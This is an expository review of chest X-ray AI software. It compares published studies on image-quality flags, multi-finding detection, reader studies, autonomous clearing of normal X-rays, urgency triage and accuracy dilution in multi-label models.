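### Image quality is a different kind of output

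A model can also report image quality, which affects how far anyone should trust its other findings. If the patient has turned slightly, one lung looks darker than the other and the heart appears to shift. A shallow breath makes the heart look wider and crowds the vessels at the bottom of the lungs, which can look like pneumonia. Poor exposure can hide a nodule or create a false haze, and cropping can cut off the top of a lung, where tuberculosis often starts.

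A low pneumothorax score is little reassurance if the image leaves out the top of the lung, because air collects there when a patient stands. A network trained to detect pneumothorax still outputs a score for such an image, and the scores for other findings can't show that the top of the lung was left out.

Quality flags also call for a different response. A radiologist needs to look at an image flagged for a mass, but when software flags a cropped lung, the radiographer may need to take another X-ray, and no expert has to read the bad one. According to *Towards Automated Quality Assurance*, staff usually notice rotation, cropping or poor exposure only after they have taken the image. A repeat takes a minute or two if the flag appears while the patient is still in the room, but if a radiologist notices the problem two days later, the patient has to come back.

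Faults are common, so a useful quality output has to pick out the images bad enough to repeat. *Application of multi-scale feature extraction and explainable machine learning* cites a study of 64,315 cases in which most images failed at least one quality criterion, and attributes 46% of rejected images to poor positioning. People disagree about which images need repeating. Operators vary, for example, in whether they repeat an image because of a shallow breath, so Matsubara, Teramoto and colleagues (2025), in *Retaking assessment system based on the inspiratory state of chest X-ray image*, built a network to make that judgment. Researchers often use a simple checklist instead. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, a study of 183 bedside X-rays, radiologists gave one point each for adequate exposure, a deep enough breath, no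 substantial tilt and no substantial rotation, and counted three or four points as good.

In *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs*, Liu, Carrion and Badawy (2025) trained two networks on 8,000 X-rays, half of which radiographers had rejected. The networks had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.95. The paper also cites earlier models with AUCs of 0.94 for both rotation and a shallow breath, 0.91 for poor exposure and 0.87 for missing anatomy.

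These figures are promising, but the test set had only 50 images, which two radiographers had chosen by hand. The network with the higher AUC caught 24 of the 25 poor images and wrongly flagged 5 of the 25 good ones. If 5% of a department's X-rays need repeating, a network with those rates would flag 48 of the 50 poor images in every 1,000, along with 190 good ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. That is tolerable if a flag only prompts the radiographer to check the image again, but repeating every flagged X-ray would expose 190 patients to unnecessary radiation.

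A model's image-quality outputs also matter when interpreting its accuracy on other findings, because researchers often remove difficult images before they test a product. Damar and Yaman excluded bedside X-rays, and other studies exclude badly positioned ones. The published sensitivity for a finding then applies only to reasonably good images, and a hospital needs a way to tell which of its own images qualify.

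### Three products on 517 abnormal X-rays

The study of INSIGHT CXR, qXR and DrAID at Heidelberg's university hospital in Germany also tested breadth. Sebastian and colleagues listed 20 diagnoses other than tuberculosis that matter in countries where tuberculosis is common, including lung cancer, heart failure and several infections, and looked for 30 patients with each. The hospital had already confirmed each diagnosis with a full work-up. FIND ran the software on its own servers, which the manufacturers could not access. One experienced radiologist, who knew neither the diagnoses nor the software's results, marked every abnormality on the 517 X-rays.

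Only 21% of the X-rays showed a single abnormality, and the median number of abnormalities was three. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity, measured against the radiologist's reading.

| Output | INSIGHT CXR | qXR | DrAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 97%, none | 94%, none | 87%, none |
| Pneumothorax | 100%, 99% | 93%, 96% | 97%, 99% |
| Opacity (any abnormal white area) | 97%, 54% | 98%, 32% | 90%, 54% |
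| Scarring | 64%, 87% | 60%, 81% | 66%, 81% |
| Enlarged heart | 55%, 97% | 47%, 100% | 51%, 100% |
| Widened mediastinum | 29%, 99% | not reported | 44%, 96% |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | 56%, 87% | not reported | 25%, 71% |

The enlarged-heart scores look poor, but the near-perfect specificity suggests that the manufacturers set the threshold high. A lower threshold would catch more enlarged hearts but also cause some false alarms. A high threshold doesn't explain DrAID's result for atelectasis, which was no better than guessing. It flagged 25% of the images that showed atelectasis and 29% of those that didn't.

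A product can miss half the enlarged hearts and still mark nearly every X-ray as abnormal because most of these patients had several abnormalities, and detecting any one of them is enough to flag the image. If a patient has three and the software detects each independently with a probability of 50%, the chance that it detects at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. In practice the detections aren't independent, since a faint or badly exposed image can hide all three, but the calculation illustrates why reporting many findings helps with triage even when the individual outputs are mediocre.

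The results for individual diseases fit this. The radiologist saw an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung or both in 29 of the 30 patients with heart failure. INSIGHT CXR and DrAID detected these signs in all 29, and qXR in 26. Of the 59 X-rays from patients with lung cancer or cancer that had spread to the lungs, INSIGHT CXR classified two as normal, qXR one and DrAID five. Sebastian and colleagues conclude that the study eases the ethical worry that tuberculosis software will miss other serious disease.

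That conclusion is too generous, because the study included no normal X-rays. A product that called every image abnormal would have scored 100%, and we can't tell from these data how close the three products come to doing that. The opacity figures are a reason to worry about this, because qXR flagged an opacity in 68% of the images where the radiologist saw none, although those images did show other disease. The researchers also dropped four X-rays that the hospital had recorded as abnormal but the radiologist considered normal, and these may have been among the subtlest in the set.

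The study also excluded bedside X-rays and any image with a visible medical device, which removed most intensive-care patients and many who had just had surgery. It therefore did not test DrAID on tubes and lines, although the model has an output for abnormal medical devices.

Lung diseases other than silicosis also triggered false tuberculosis flags. INSIGHT CXR flagged 70% of patients with bronchiectasis, and qXR flagged all six patients with a lung abscess. Once the sputum test is negative, a broad product's other outputs can at least prompt a referral.

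### Do doctors read better with a broad model?

The evidence so far concerns software alone, but in most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision. Researchers test doctors and software together in reader studies, where the same doctors interpret the same X-rays with and without the software.

The broadest of these, *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), had 20 radiologists read 2,568 cases without the 124-finding Annalise model and again with it, three months apart. Across 127 findings, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.713 to 0.808 with the model. Their accuracy improved for 102 findings and fell for none. The model alone reached an AUC of 0.957, so the radiologists achieved only part of the possible improvement.

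Anderson and colleagues tested Chest-CAD with 24 physicians, six of them radiologists, on 238 cases. Every physician improved with its help, and the average AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.874. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.900, and that of internal medicine specialists from 0.800 to 0.895. With help, the non-radiologists were about as accurate as the radiologists and read about ten seconds faster per case. Sensitivity rose from 76% to 86%, and specificity from 84% to 87%.

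Both studies come largely from the companies that make the products. Seah and colleagues also used an enriched set of cases, with more abnormal findings than a hospital would normally see. This makes rare findings possible to study, but it also gives the software many chances to correct a miss and relatively few to raise a false alarm.

Newer results are less favourable. In a 2026 study by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, five radiologists with one to six years' experience read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. No product consistently improved accuracy, according to EMJ's summary, *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Some radiologists became less accurate on nodules and fluid around the lung with some products because they accepted false positives. Three of the five read 6 to 17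 seconds faster per case, and four felt more confident.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (Giuliani, Masci and colleagues, 2026) tested INSIGHT CXR in Rome with two radiologists in their first year of practice, who read 500 X-rays for ten findings. With the software, sensitivity rose from 81% to nearly 100% for one radiologist and from 83% to 99% for the other. Specificity fell from 93% to 88% and from 96% to 90%, respectively. The radiologists had accepted some of the software's false positives without much scrutiny.

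The reported gain in sensitivity is probably too large. The senior radiologist who set the reference standard could see the software's output, so agreement with the software could have been counted as accuracy. The figures for enlarged hearts are also inconsistent. Giuliani and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97%, but the senior radiologist found 56 enlarged hearts and the software flagged only 43, so sensitivity could be at most 77%. The loss of specificity is more believable, because the study's design should have hidden it.

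The Munich study is better evidence of accuracy in ordinary practice than the older studies, because it used consecutive patients and checked the results against clinical reports and, where available, CT scans. But the radiologists were looking for only five findings, all of which they would check for anyway. A broad model should help most with findings the reader isn't looking for, which this study couldn't measure because it named the five findings in advance.

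Damar and Yaman compared AI software with one emergency physician, who had no information about the patients' symptoms. In 48% of patients with a pneumothorax on CT, the software detected it and the physician missed it. The figure for rib fractures was 44%. The physician also caught findings that the software missed, including a quarter of all cases of atelectasis. Counting a finding whenever either of them reported it gives a sensitivity of 78% to 98%, depending on the finding, but lowers specificity. The software and the physician made different mistakes, but the combined result was calculated from separate readings, so it doesn't show whether the physician would have believed the software's correct flags.

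General-purpose models may soon change the comparison. In *ReXVQA* (2025), the medical AI model MedGemma correctly answered 84% of questions on 200 chest X-ray cases, compared with 77% for the best of three human readers, although two other models scored only 25% and 38%. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports US clearance for software built on a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to specific tasks. The software detects and marks nodules, pneumothorax and abnormalities of the mediastinum, among other findings. Developers can add findings to such models with much less new training data, so technical constraints limit the number of findings less than before.

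### When nobody can act on the finding

Detecting an abnormality helps a patient only if someone acts on it. The cases from Lesotho and South Africa support this objection as much as they support broader software. A radiologist had identified all four abnormalities, but the woman with the malformed vessel remembered hearing only that she had neither tuberculosis nor COVID-19, and the young man with bronchiectasis was getting no care. Software that reported more findings would not have helped either of them, because the failure came after the radiologist had read their X-rays correctly.

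Glaser and colleagues accept this and call for a proper referral system alongside broader software. The Central European cancer study had such a system, in which an external panel reviewed the flagged images, patients had a CT scan within 29 days, and staff checked outcomes every month. The 4,288 follow-ups average about five a month per hospital, which seems manageable for a hospital with a CT scanner.

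Software that reports many findings has the most to offer in the places least able to follow up on them. In a hospital with a radiologist, somebody will eventually look at the whole image, but in a community screening tent the software may be the only reader, and the nearest CT scanner for follow-up may be a day's travel away.

Even there, the next step for some findings is simple. A health worker can measure the blood pressure of someone with an enlarged heart, listen to the chest of someone with fluid around a lung, or send a patient with a pneumothorax to the nearest hospital by road. Staff can retake a cropped X-ray without a referral. Reporting a small nodule is harder to justify if the patient can't get a scan, because the report may only cause months of worry.

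A programme can therefore switch on only the findings that local staff can treat or refer, and add nodules when a scanner becomes available nearby. Switching on another finding in a multi-finding model mostly requires changing settings and testing locally, whereas a programme with a tuberculosis-only product would have to buy and install another product.

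## The case for separating normal from abnormal X-rays first

The third view starts from the radiologist's time rather than from a list of one or 124 findings. About half of the chest X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands are normal, and each takes a radiologist or trainee three to four minutes, according to a case study by Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that sells software that identifies normal X-rays. If software could reliably recognise the normal X-rays, the hospital could file them and save that time.

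Deciding whether an X-ray is normal requires more breadth than scoring 124 separate findings, even though the output is a single yes or no. A low score from a tuberculosis model only makes tuberculosis unlikely. To call an X-ray normal, software also has to exclude cancer, broken ribs, misplaced tubes and diseases too rare to be on any list of findings.

The version of INSIGHT CXR that Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues tested in Moscow (*AI-Based CXR First Reading*, 2023) scored ten findings. They note that it didn't detect fractures, emphysema, interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), misplaced tubes or foreign bodies. An X-ray showing only a broken rib could therefore score low on all ten findings.

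### Diseases left out of training

In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) tested what models do with diseases they haven't learned. They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients, and treated consolidation, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart as known diseases. The six unknown diseases were pneumothorax, fractures, atelectasis, lung lesions, fluid in the lungs and other disease of the pleura, the lining around the lung. They then trained four models.

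| Model | Training images | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| All Diseases | All | "No disease" and all nine diseases |
| Any Disease | All | "No disease" only |
| Subset-Unlabeled | All | "No disease" and the three known diseases |
| Subset-Unseen | Only those without the six unknown diseases | "No disease" and the three known diseases |

The first experiment tested how well each model separated normal from diseased images in a test set of 500 X-ray studies. Subset-Unseen, which was trained without images of the six unknown diseases, had an AUC 0.010 below that of the models trained on images of all the diseases. When an unknown disease appeared alone, Subset-Unseen's AUC was 0.028 below that of Subset-Unlabeled, but the two models didn't differ significantly on images with only known diseases.

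Shi and colleagues conclude that a model is likely to report "no disease" when an unfamiliar disease appears by itself. The direction of the result supports this conclusion, but an AUC gap of 0.028 is small, and a hospital can't work out from it how many patients the model would wrongly clear at a given threshold.

Subset-Unlabeled did as well as the models trained on everything, although its training data had no labels for the six diseases. Apparently it was enough to include images of them without the "no disease" label. This is encouraging for the third view because it suggests that developers don't have to label each disease by name, but they do need examples of each in the training images, correctly marked as not normal.

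In the second experiment, the models had to detect the three known diseases on images that could also show unknown ones. Subset-Unseen was not significantly worse than All Diseases. Subset-Unlabeled was better than All Diseases by 0.033, which is relevant to whether extra findings reduce accuracy. An unknown disease therefore doesn't stop a model from detecting a known one on the same image, so the patient most at risk is one whose only abnormality is unknown to the model.

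The third experiment reused the models' features, the numbers they use to calculate their final scores. Shi and colleagues used the features from 200 labelled X-ray studies to train a small classifier to recognise whether any of the six unknown diseases was present. It reached an average AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.860 for a classifier trained on the final scores. Shi and colleagues suggest that the last layer discards information that is irrelevant to its own labels. Even the features from Subset-Unseen gave an AUC of 0.870.

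A developer may therefore be able to extend a model with a few hundred labelled images. But the classifier only detected that one of the six diseases was present, without identifying which, and it was trained on labelled examples of all six. Diseases also tend to occur together, so it may have relied partly on signs of the known diseases. Shi and colleagues had no images from a second source to check this.

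Later research has mostly tried to recognise a new disease with no labelled examples. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, for instance, describes a contest in which models had to recognise six conditions kept out of training, including goitre and scoliosis. *Diagnosis by Composition* (2026) withheld one disease at a time from a vision-language model, which then had to identify that disease from visible findings it shares with others. The method had a higher AUC than all the methods it was compared with on each of the six withheld diseases, and the gain was statistically significant on four. One of those other methods used the same network and training images but learned disease names instead of findings.

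These models make it much easier to add findings to a list, but they still need a written description of each one. A model that clears X-rays as normal also has to detect abnormalities that nobody thought to describe.

### One answer from many scores

Some researchers build the normal-or-abnormal answer from a product's existing outputs. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, did this with INSIGHT CXR, which scores each of its ten findings from 0 to 100:

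normality = 100 − highest of the ten finding scores

If the highest score is 8, normality is 92, and the software clears the X-ray if 92 is above the threshold. The rule is simple, but it can't detect anything outside the ten findings, and a false alarm on any one of them keeps a normal X-ray in the queue.

Another option is to train an output on abnormality in general. TRIA, a Brazilian product, has one alongside its outputs for specific findings. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* tested it on 568 normal and 477 abnormal X-rays from a São Paulo hospital, in a study that the manufacturer funded. The general output alone had an AUC of 0.911. Adding up all the scores, with the general one counted twice, raised this to 0.927. Of 38 X-rays on which TRIA's opacity output missed an opacity, the software still classified 25 as abnormal.

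The combined score had a sensitivity of 84.5%, so it missed about 74 of the 477 abnormal X-rays. That miss rate may be acceptable for reordering a worklist, but it is far too high for ruling out abnormalities. The researchers also selected the abnormal X-rays by searching reports for seven terms, such as "pneumonia" and "nodule". An X-ray whose only abnormality was a fracture would not have been included, so the study can't show how well the general output detects findings outside those terms.

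Nikitin, Plaksin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the methods of operation of the artificial intelligence system*, compared several ways to screen out normal X-rays at very high sensitivity. Averaging several outputs, each trained to detect disease, worked best and screened out over 74% of the X-rays.

### How many X-rays software can set aside

Schalekamp and colleagues ran their normality score on 1,670 consecutive X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, which three chest radiologists had sorted into five categories. They tried the manufacturer's default threshold and a more conservative one.

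| Radiologists' category | All X-rays | Set aside, conservative | Set aside, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 479 | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 332 | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 339 | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 501 | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,670 | 314 | 753 |

The conservative threshold cleared 53% of the normal X-rays. This would have cut the number of reports by 15%, counting the bedside, paediatric and incomplete X-rays that the study excluded but radiologists still had to read. The default threshold would have cut the number by 36%, but it would have missed seven times as many urgent findings. In both cases, the percentage of time saved would be smaller, because radiologists read normal X-rays faster than complicated ones.

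Only one of the four urgent findings missed at the conservative threshold was clearly serious, a mass at the root of the left lung that CT confirmed and all three radiologists called urgent. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that INSIGHT CXR missed it because its output for a widened mediastinum covers only the upper mediastinum. Another missed finding was a lymph node that earlier and later CT scans showed to be stable.

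In a larger Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner and colleagues (2024) adapted a commercial product to estimate the probability that an X-ray was "remarkable", meaning that it showed any finding on a predefined list. They tested it at several sensitivity levels on X-rays from 1,961 adults at four hospitals, and 1,231 of the X-rays were remarkable. *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (Gotkine, 2024) gives the share of unremarkable X-rays cleared at each sensitivity, and the other columns can be calculated from those shares.

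| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of all X-rays set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% (about 179 of 730) | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% (about 344) | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% (about 385) | about 25 | 21% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% nearly doubles the number of unremarkable X-rays cleared and adds about 11 misses. Lowering it further to 98.0% adds about 13 more misses but clears only 41 more unremarkable X-rays, so 99.0% looks like the better compromise.

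Plesner and colleagues also graded the severity of the misses. The hospitals' original radiology reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the software was set to the same sensitivity, both missed about 158 X-rays, but about 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with about 14 of the reports'. The software's rate of critical misses was no higher than the reports' once its sensitivity reached 95.4%, which all three settings in the table exceed.

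One critical miss at the 98.0% setting was a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein. The radiology report had also called that X-ray unremarkable, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI weeds out unremarkable chest X-rays*, and at 99.0% the software detected it. Plesner told Medical Xpress that hospitals should test one of these thresholds prospectively before using the method widely.

The January 2026 review by Vasilev and colleagues reaches a more confident conclusion, that such software is ready for clinical use, even though it rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Its headline figure, that software can set aside an average of 42.3% of X-rays, is unreliable. It matches the unweighted average of twelve results from very different populations, two of which are shares of normal X-rays instead of all X-rays. The Dutch figure should be 19%, not 53%, and the figure for an earlier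 Danish study should be about 8%, not 28%. The lowest result is therefore well below the 15% that the review gives as the bottom of the range.

The review relies heavily on a prospective trial in Moscow run by several of the same researchers. Vasilev reports in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* that three products sorted 575,549 screening X-rays and classified 54.8% as normal, with clinically significant errors in 0.05% of cases. That is about 290 errors among 315,000 cleared X-rays, or one in 1,090, a very good result if the checking was thorough.

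The perfect specificity that the review reports for the trial is not believable. It would mean that none of the 260,000 X-rays the software flagged was normal, even though the researchers had tuned the software for maximum sensitivity, which usually increases false alarms.

### Healthy patients and definitions of "normal"

The benefit depends on how many patients are healthy. If p is the share of X-rays that are abnormal,

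share set aside = specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p

In the Danish study, 63% of X-rays were remarkable, and the software would set aside 18% of all X-rays at the 99.0% setting. If only 10% of patients had an abnormality and the accuracy stayed the same, it would set aside 42%.

Results for ChestLink, Oxipit's product for clearing normal X-rays, follow this pattern. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that ChestLink cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays in the earlier Danish study, from 2023, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. Oxipit reports a specificity of 36.4% in Finnish primary care, where nearly half of 9,579 X-rays were normal, which works out to clearing about 18% of all X-rays. Hospitals with the sickest patients therefore gain the least, even though their radiologists may be the busiest.

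High accuracy is also easier to achieve when nearly everyone is healthy. If 1% of X-rays are abnormal, software that clears every image is right 99% of the time. A screening programme should therefore report how many abnormal X-rays the software cleared, as well as its overall accuracy.

Studies also define "normal" differently, which can change the error count several-fold. The Dutch study classified an X-ray showing a pacemaker as "clinically irrelevant" rather than "normal". Of the 314 X-rays cleared at the conservative threshold, 60 were errors under the strict definition of normal, but 15 were errors if clinically irrelevant findings don't count. In the 2023 Danish study, ChestLink wrongly cleared ten X-rays, nine of which the radiologists had classified as abnormal but unremarkable. The tenth showed a subtle pneumonia, which the original clinical report had also missed, according to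 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

The Moscow trial used a much stricter definition of normal, under which age-related changes and the effects of past surgery counted as "not normal". Radiologists don't usually report that way. In the earlier Moscow test of INSIGHT CXR, 139 of the 153 false alarms confirmed by experts involved findings such as mild scarring, calcification or a slightly enlarged heart. The radiologists had either not seen these or not thought them worth reporting. Some radiologists would write "age norm" for such an X-ray.

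That disagreement helps explain why the product's AUC fell from 0.94 on 73 selected cases to 0.84 on 4,752 routine ones. The researchers suggest giving the software the patient's age. Before choosing a threshold, a hospital also has to decide which abnormalities it is willing to leave unreported.

### Where software reports without a radiologist

Moscow has gone furthest with this approach. Software there has sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal since May 2024, under a decree from the mayor, according to HealthManagement (2026). A normal report goes straight into the patient's record, where the patient and doctor can read it. A radiologist reviews the abnormal images and reports within 24 hours.

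In the European Union, ChestLink has held a certificate for autonomous use since 2022. Sectra (2026), a Swedish imaging company that bought ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, this spring, describes the certificate as the first of its kind for chest X-rays. The software signs off images it rates as normal with high confidence and removes them from the worklist. Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, uses it for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports. Most of those people are probably healthy, so the software should help most with these check-ups.

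The certificate allows the company to sell the software, but national law can still require a doctor's approval. Leiden tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found it could report 15–20% of them with 99.9% sensitivity. The hospital takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, and each takes three to four minutes to read, so this would save 36 to 80 minutes a day. But Dutch law requires a physician to validate the result, so Leiden has not moved to autonomous reporting.

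Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at Norway's Vestre Viken health trust in which ChestLink drafts reports for normal X-rays and radiologists check them. Autonomous use is a later goal.

Elsewhere, broad software mostly supports a human reader. In August, Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) in England introduced a tool that covers 124 findings to prioritise X-rays for a reporting clinician. In the United States, where the labels of triage products don't allow rule-out, Aidoc is developing software that drafts preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The software received the FDA's breakthrough status in June (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), but Aidoc can't sell it without further authorisation.

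Researchers in Moscow have proposed having two independent products read every X-ray, with a radiologist checking any image that either product flags. Vasilev and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the cost saving from 43.7% to 40.4%. Double reading should catch some errors, although two products that learned from similar images may miss the same things. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) warn in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* that a poor choice of products could make the system less efficient, since each one adds its own false alarms.

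### Sorting the abnormal X-rays by urgency

An "abnormal" flag does little to prioritize a hospital's worklist. In the Dutch study, 71% of the X-rays were abnormal by the strict definition, so if all of them were moved ahead of the normal ones, an X-ray showing a collapsed lung would still be in a long queue with those showing old scars and pacemakers.

Changi General Hospital in Singapore tested Lunit's CXR Triage, which sorts X-rays into normal, non-urgent and urgent. Between August and December 2023, it processed 20,944 X-rays from the emergency department, and radiologists reported all of them. According to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings*, 28.6% were normal, 61.2% non-urgent and 10.2% urgent.

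| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89% | 93% |
| Non-urgent | 93% | 91% |
| Urgent | 82% | 99% |

The urgent group is small and most of its X-rays are labelled correctly, so a doctor has good reason to open those images first. But the software's sensitivity was 82%, so it put roughly 400 urgent X-rays in the other groups, where they could wait longer than before.

The normal group is not safe enough for rule-out. A specificity of 93% implies that the software called about 1,000 abnormal X-rays normal. Vasilev and colleagues reconstruct only 299 from the same study, but that is still one in 20 of the X-rays the software called normal.

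The study also compared median turnaround times, which were 8.5 minutes for the software and 432 minutes for the radiologists. The software produced only a category, whereas the radiologists produced a full report. Patients would benefit only if an emergency doctor acted on the category before the report arrived, and the comparison didn't measure that.

A radiologist who sees only an urgency group still doesn't know what the software has detected. This matters most for subtle findings. The Yichang radiologists had already read 159 of the flagged tuberculosis X-rays without naming the disease, and an "abnormal" label alone might not have changed their minds. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, when ChestLink can't clear an X-ray, it moves the image to the worklist and can also mark any of 75 findings on it.

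## Does learning more findings make a model worse at each one?

A network that reports 75 or 124 findings calculates all of them from the same features. When a developer adds rib fractures to the list, training changes the filters that the network already uses to detect a collapsed lung, which could make it better or worse at that task. Accuracy dilution is a loss of accuracy on one finding caused by training the same model to detect others.

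The cleanest way to test whether learning more findings makes a model worse at each one is to train two models with the same network on the same images, changing only the number of labels. Few researchers have done this with chest X-rays, and the existing comparisons have produced conflicting results.

### How one network learns many findings

During training, the network scores an image, and the training software compares each score with the label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. For one finding, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy:

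error = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the score, and y is 1 if the finding is labeled present and 0 otherwise. When y is 1, a score of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors.

With several findings, the software adds up the errors. Gündel, Ghesu and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels*, used a weighted sum:

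total error = sum over all findings of −[a × y × log p + b × (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

a = (P + N) ÷ P and b = (P + N) ÷ N

P is the number of training images with the finding and N is the number without it. The weights matter because some findings are much rarer than others. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues, 2018) counts 227 hernias and 19,894 infiltrations among the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14. The weights make an image showing a hernia count 494 times as much in the hernia error, and an image showing infiltration count 5.6 times as much in the infiltration error. Every finding then has the same total weight, because a × P and b × N both equal P + N.

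Weighting doesn't add new examples, though, so a network that gives hernia a weight of 494 is still trained on only 227 hernias. Baltruschat and colleagues tried similar weights, noticed no significant difference and went back to a plain average of the errors. Across five different splits of the data, their AUC for hernia had a standard deviation of up to 0.05. A gap of a few hundredths between two models on a rare finding may therefore be due to chance.

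The total error determines how training changes the shared features. Leaving out the a and b weights, training pushes a feature on a given image by an amount proportional to

sum over all findings of (y − p) × w

where w is the weight that each finding's output gives to the feature. Suppose a feature responds to white patches at the bottom of the lung and has a weight of 1 for both atelectasis and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus). An X-ray shows only atelectasis, and the network scores both findings at 0.6. Atelectasis contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and consolidation contributes 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The total is −0.2, so training weakens the feature, although a model that learned only atelectasis would have strengthened it.

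This conflicting update can be harmful or useful. If the network has no room for another feature, it loses some of the evidence it uses to detect atelectasis. If it does have room, the conflict pushes it to learn a feature that separates the two conditions, such as the shift of nearby structures towards a collapsed part of the lung.

### Reasons to expect a gain or a loss

Shared features should help most with rare findings. A few hundred examples are too few to teach a network what ribs, vessels and the edge of the heart look like, but the network can learn this from images of common findings and use it to detect the rare ones.

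Breadth also lets developers combine datasets with different labels. Gündel and colleagues merged ChestX-ray14, which has 14 labels, with images from a US cancer screening trial, PLCO, which has 12. They gave each of the 26 labels its own output, even when two had the same name, because the two datasets' radiologists might have defined them differently. During training, the error for each image counted only the labels from its own dataset. The last layer therefore learned each set of labels separately, while the earlier layers learned from all 297,541 images.

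However, a long list of findings usually includes some with very few positive examples. Majdi and Rodriguez (2026) point out in *Taxlifier* that this scarcity biases a model towards answering "negative", which is nearly always correct for a rare disease. Unless the developer corrects for the imbalance, common findings also produce most of the large errors and so have the most influence on the shared features.

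Labels also tend to get noisier as the list grows, because radiologists can't check dozens of labels on every image. Gündel and colleagues asked two experienced radiologists to re-read 565 of the PLCO X-rays. On average, neither radiologist saw any sign of the abnormality in 49% of the cases where the dataset recorded one. The figure was 8% for bone and soft-tissue lesions and 74% for granulomas, small lumps left by inflammation.

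A single-condition model trained on the same labels would have the same problem, but its developer has only one label to clean up. Label noise also affects the test results. The network's average AUC was 0.800 against the original labels and 0.861 against the majority vote of the three readings. It was 0.945 on cases where all three readings agreed, though these exclude the hardest images. A broad model can therefore look worse than a narrow one only because its test labels are worse.

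### Two CT studies with opposite results

Two of the most direct comparisons used CT scans instead of X-rays. Both came from Duke University and share two authors, but the results favoured narrow models in one and broad models in the other.

In *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (2022), Tushar, D'Anniballe and colleagues compared one-disease classifiers with a joint model for atelectasis, nodules, emphysema and pleural effusion. Software extracted the labels from the written reports of 5,044 body scans, and the researchers checked the labels of the 771 test volumes by hand. The one-disease classifiers were significantly better for nodules and atelectasis and about equal for emphysema and effusion. According to the abstract, the one-disease classifiers did better in every disease category, which overstates the result.

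The two kinds of model also had different tasks. The nodule classifier learned to separate scans with nodules from scans with no apparent disease, whereas the joint model had to separate nodules from everything else. Many patients with nodules also have emphysema or fluid around the lung, which are much larger and easier to see than nodules. The nodule classifier could therefore score well by detecting these other conditions, without learning what a nodule looks like.

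Tushar and colleagues suspect that this happened. The AUC for nodules was below 0.65 when the scan showed no other disease and above 0.80 when it also showed emphysema. The abstract gives this pattern for the nodule classifier, and the results section describes a similar one for the joint model, so both models may have relied on the larger disease. They also warn that the joint model's lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean it is worse.

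Draelos, Dov and colleagues (2020) ran a larger and more even comparison in *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes*. They trained one network on nine labels and another, identical except for its last layer, on those nine plus 74 more. They trained both on the same scans, from a collection of 36,316, and tested them on 7,209 others. The broader model was better at all nine findings, and every difference was statistically significant. The table shows six of the nine.

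| Finding | Test scans with it | AUC, 9 labels | AUC, 83 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 5,617 | 0.682 | 0.718 |
| Opacity | 3,877 | 0.617 | 0.740 |
| Pleural effusion | 1,404 | 0.945 | 0.951 |
| Mass | 863 | 0.624 | 0.773 |
| Enlarged heart | 649 | 0.791 | 0.851 |
| Pneumothorax | 205 | 0.816 | 0.904 |

The average over all nine rose from 0.726 to 0.802. Pleural effusion, which the narrower model already detected well, hardly changed.

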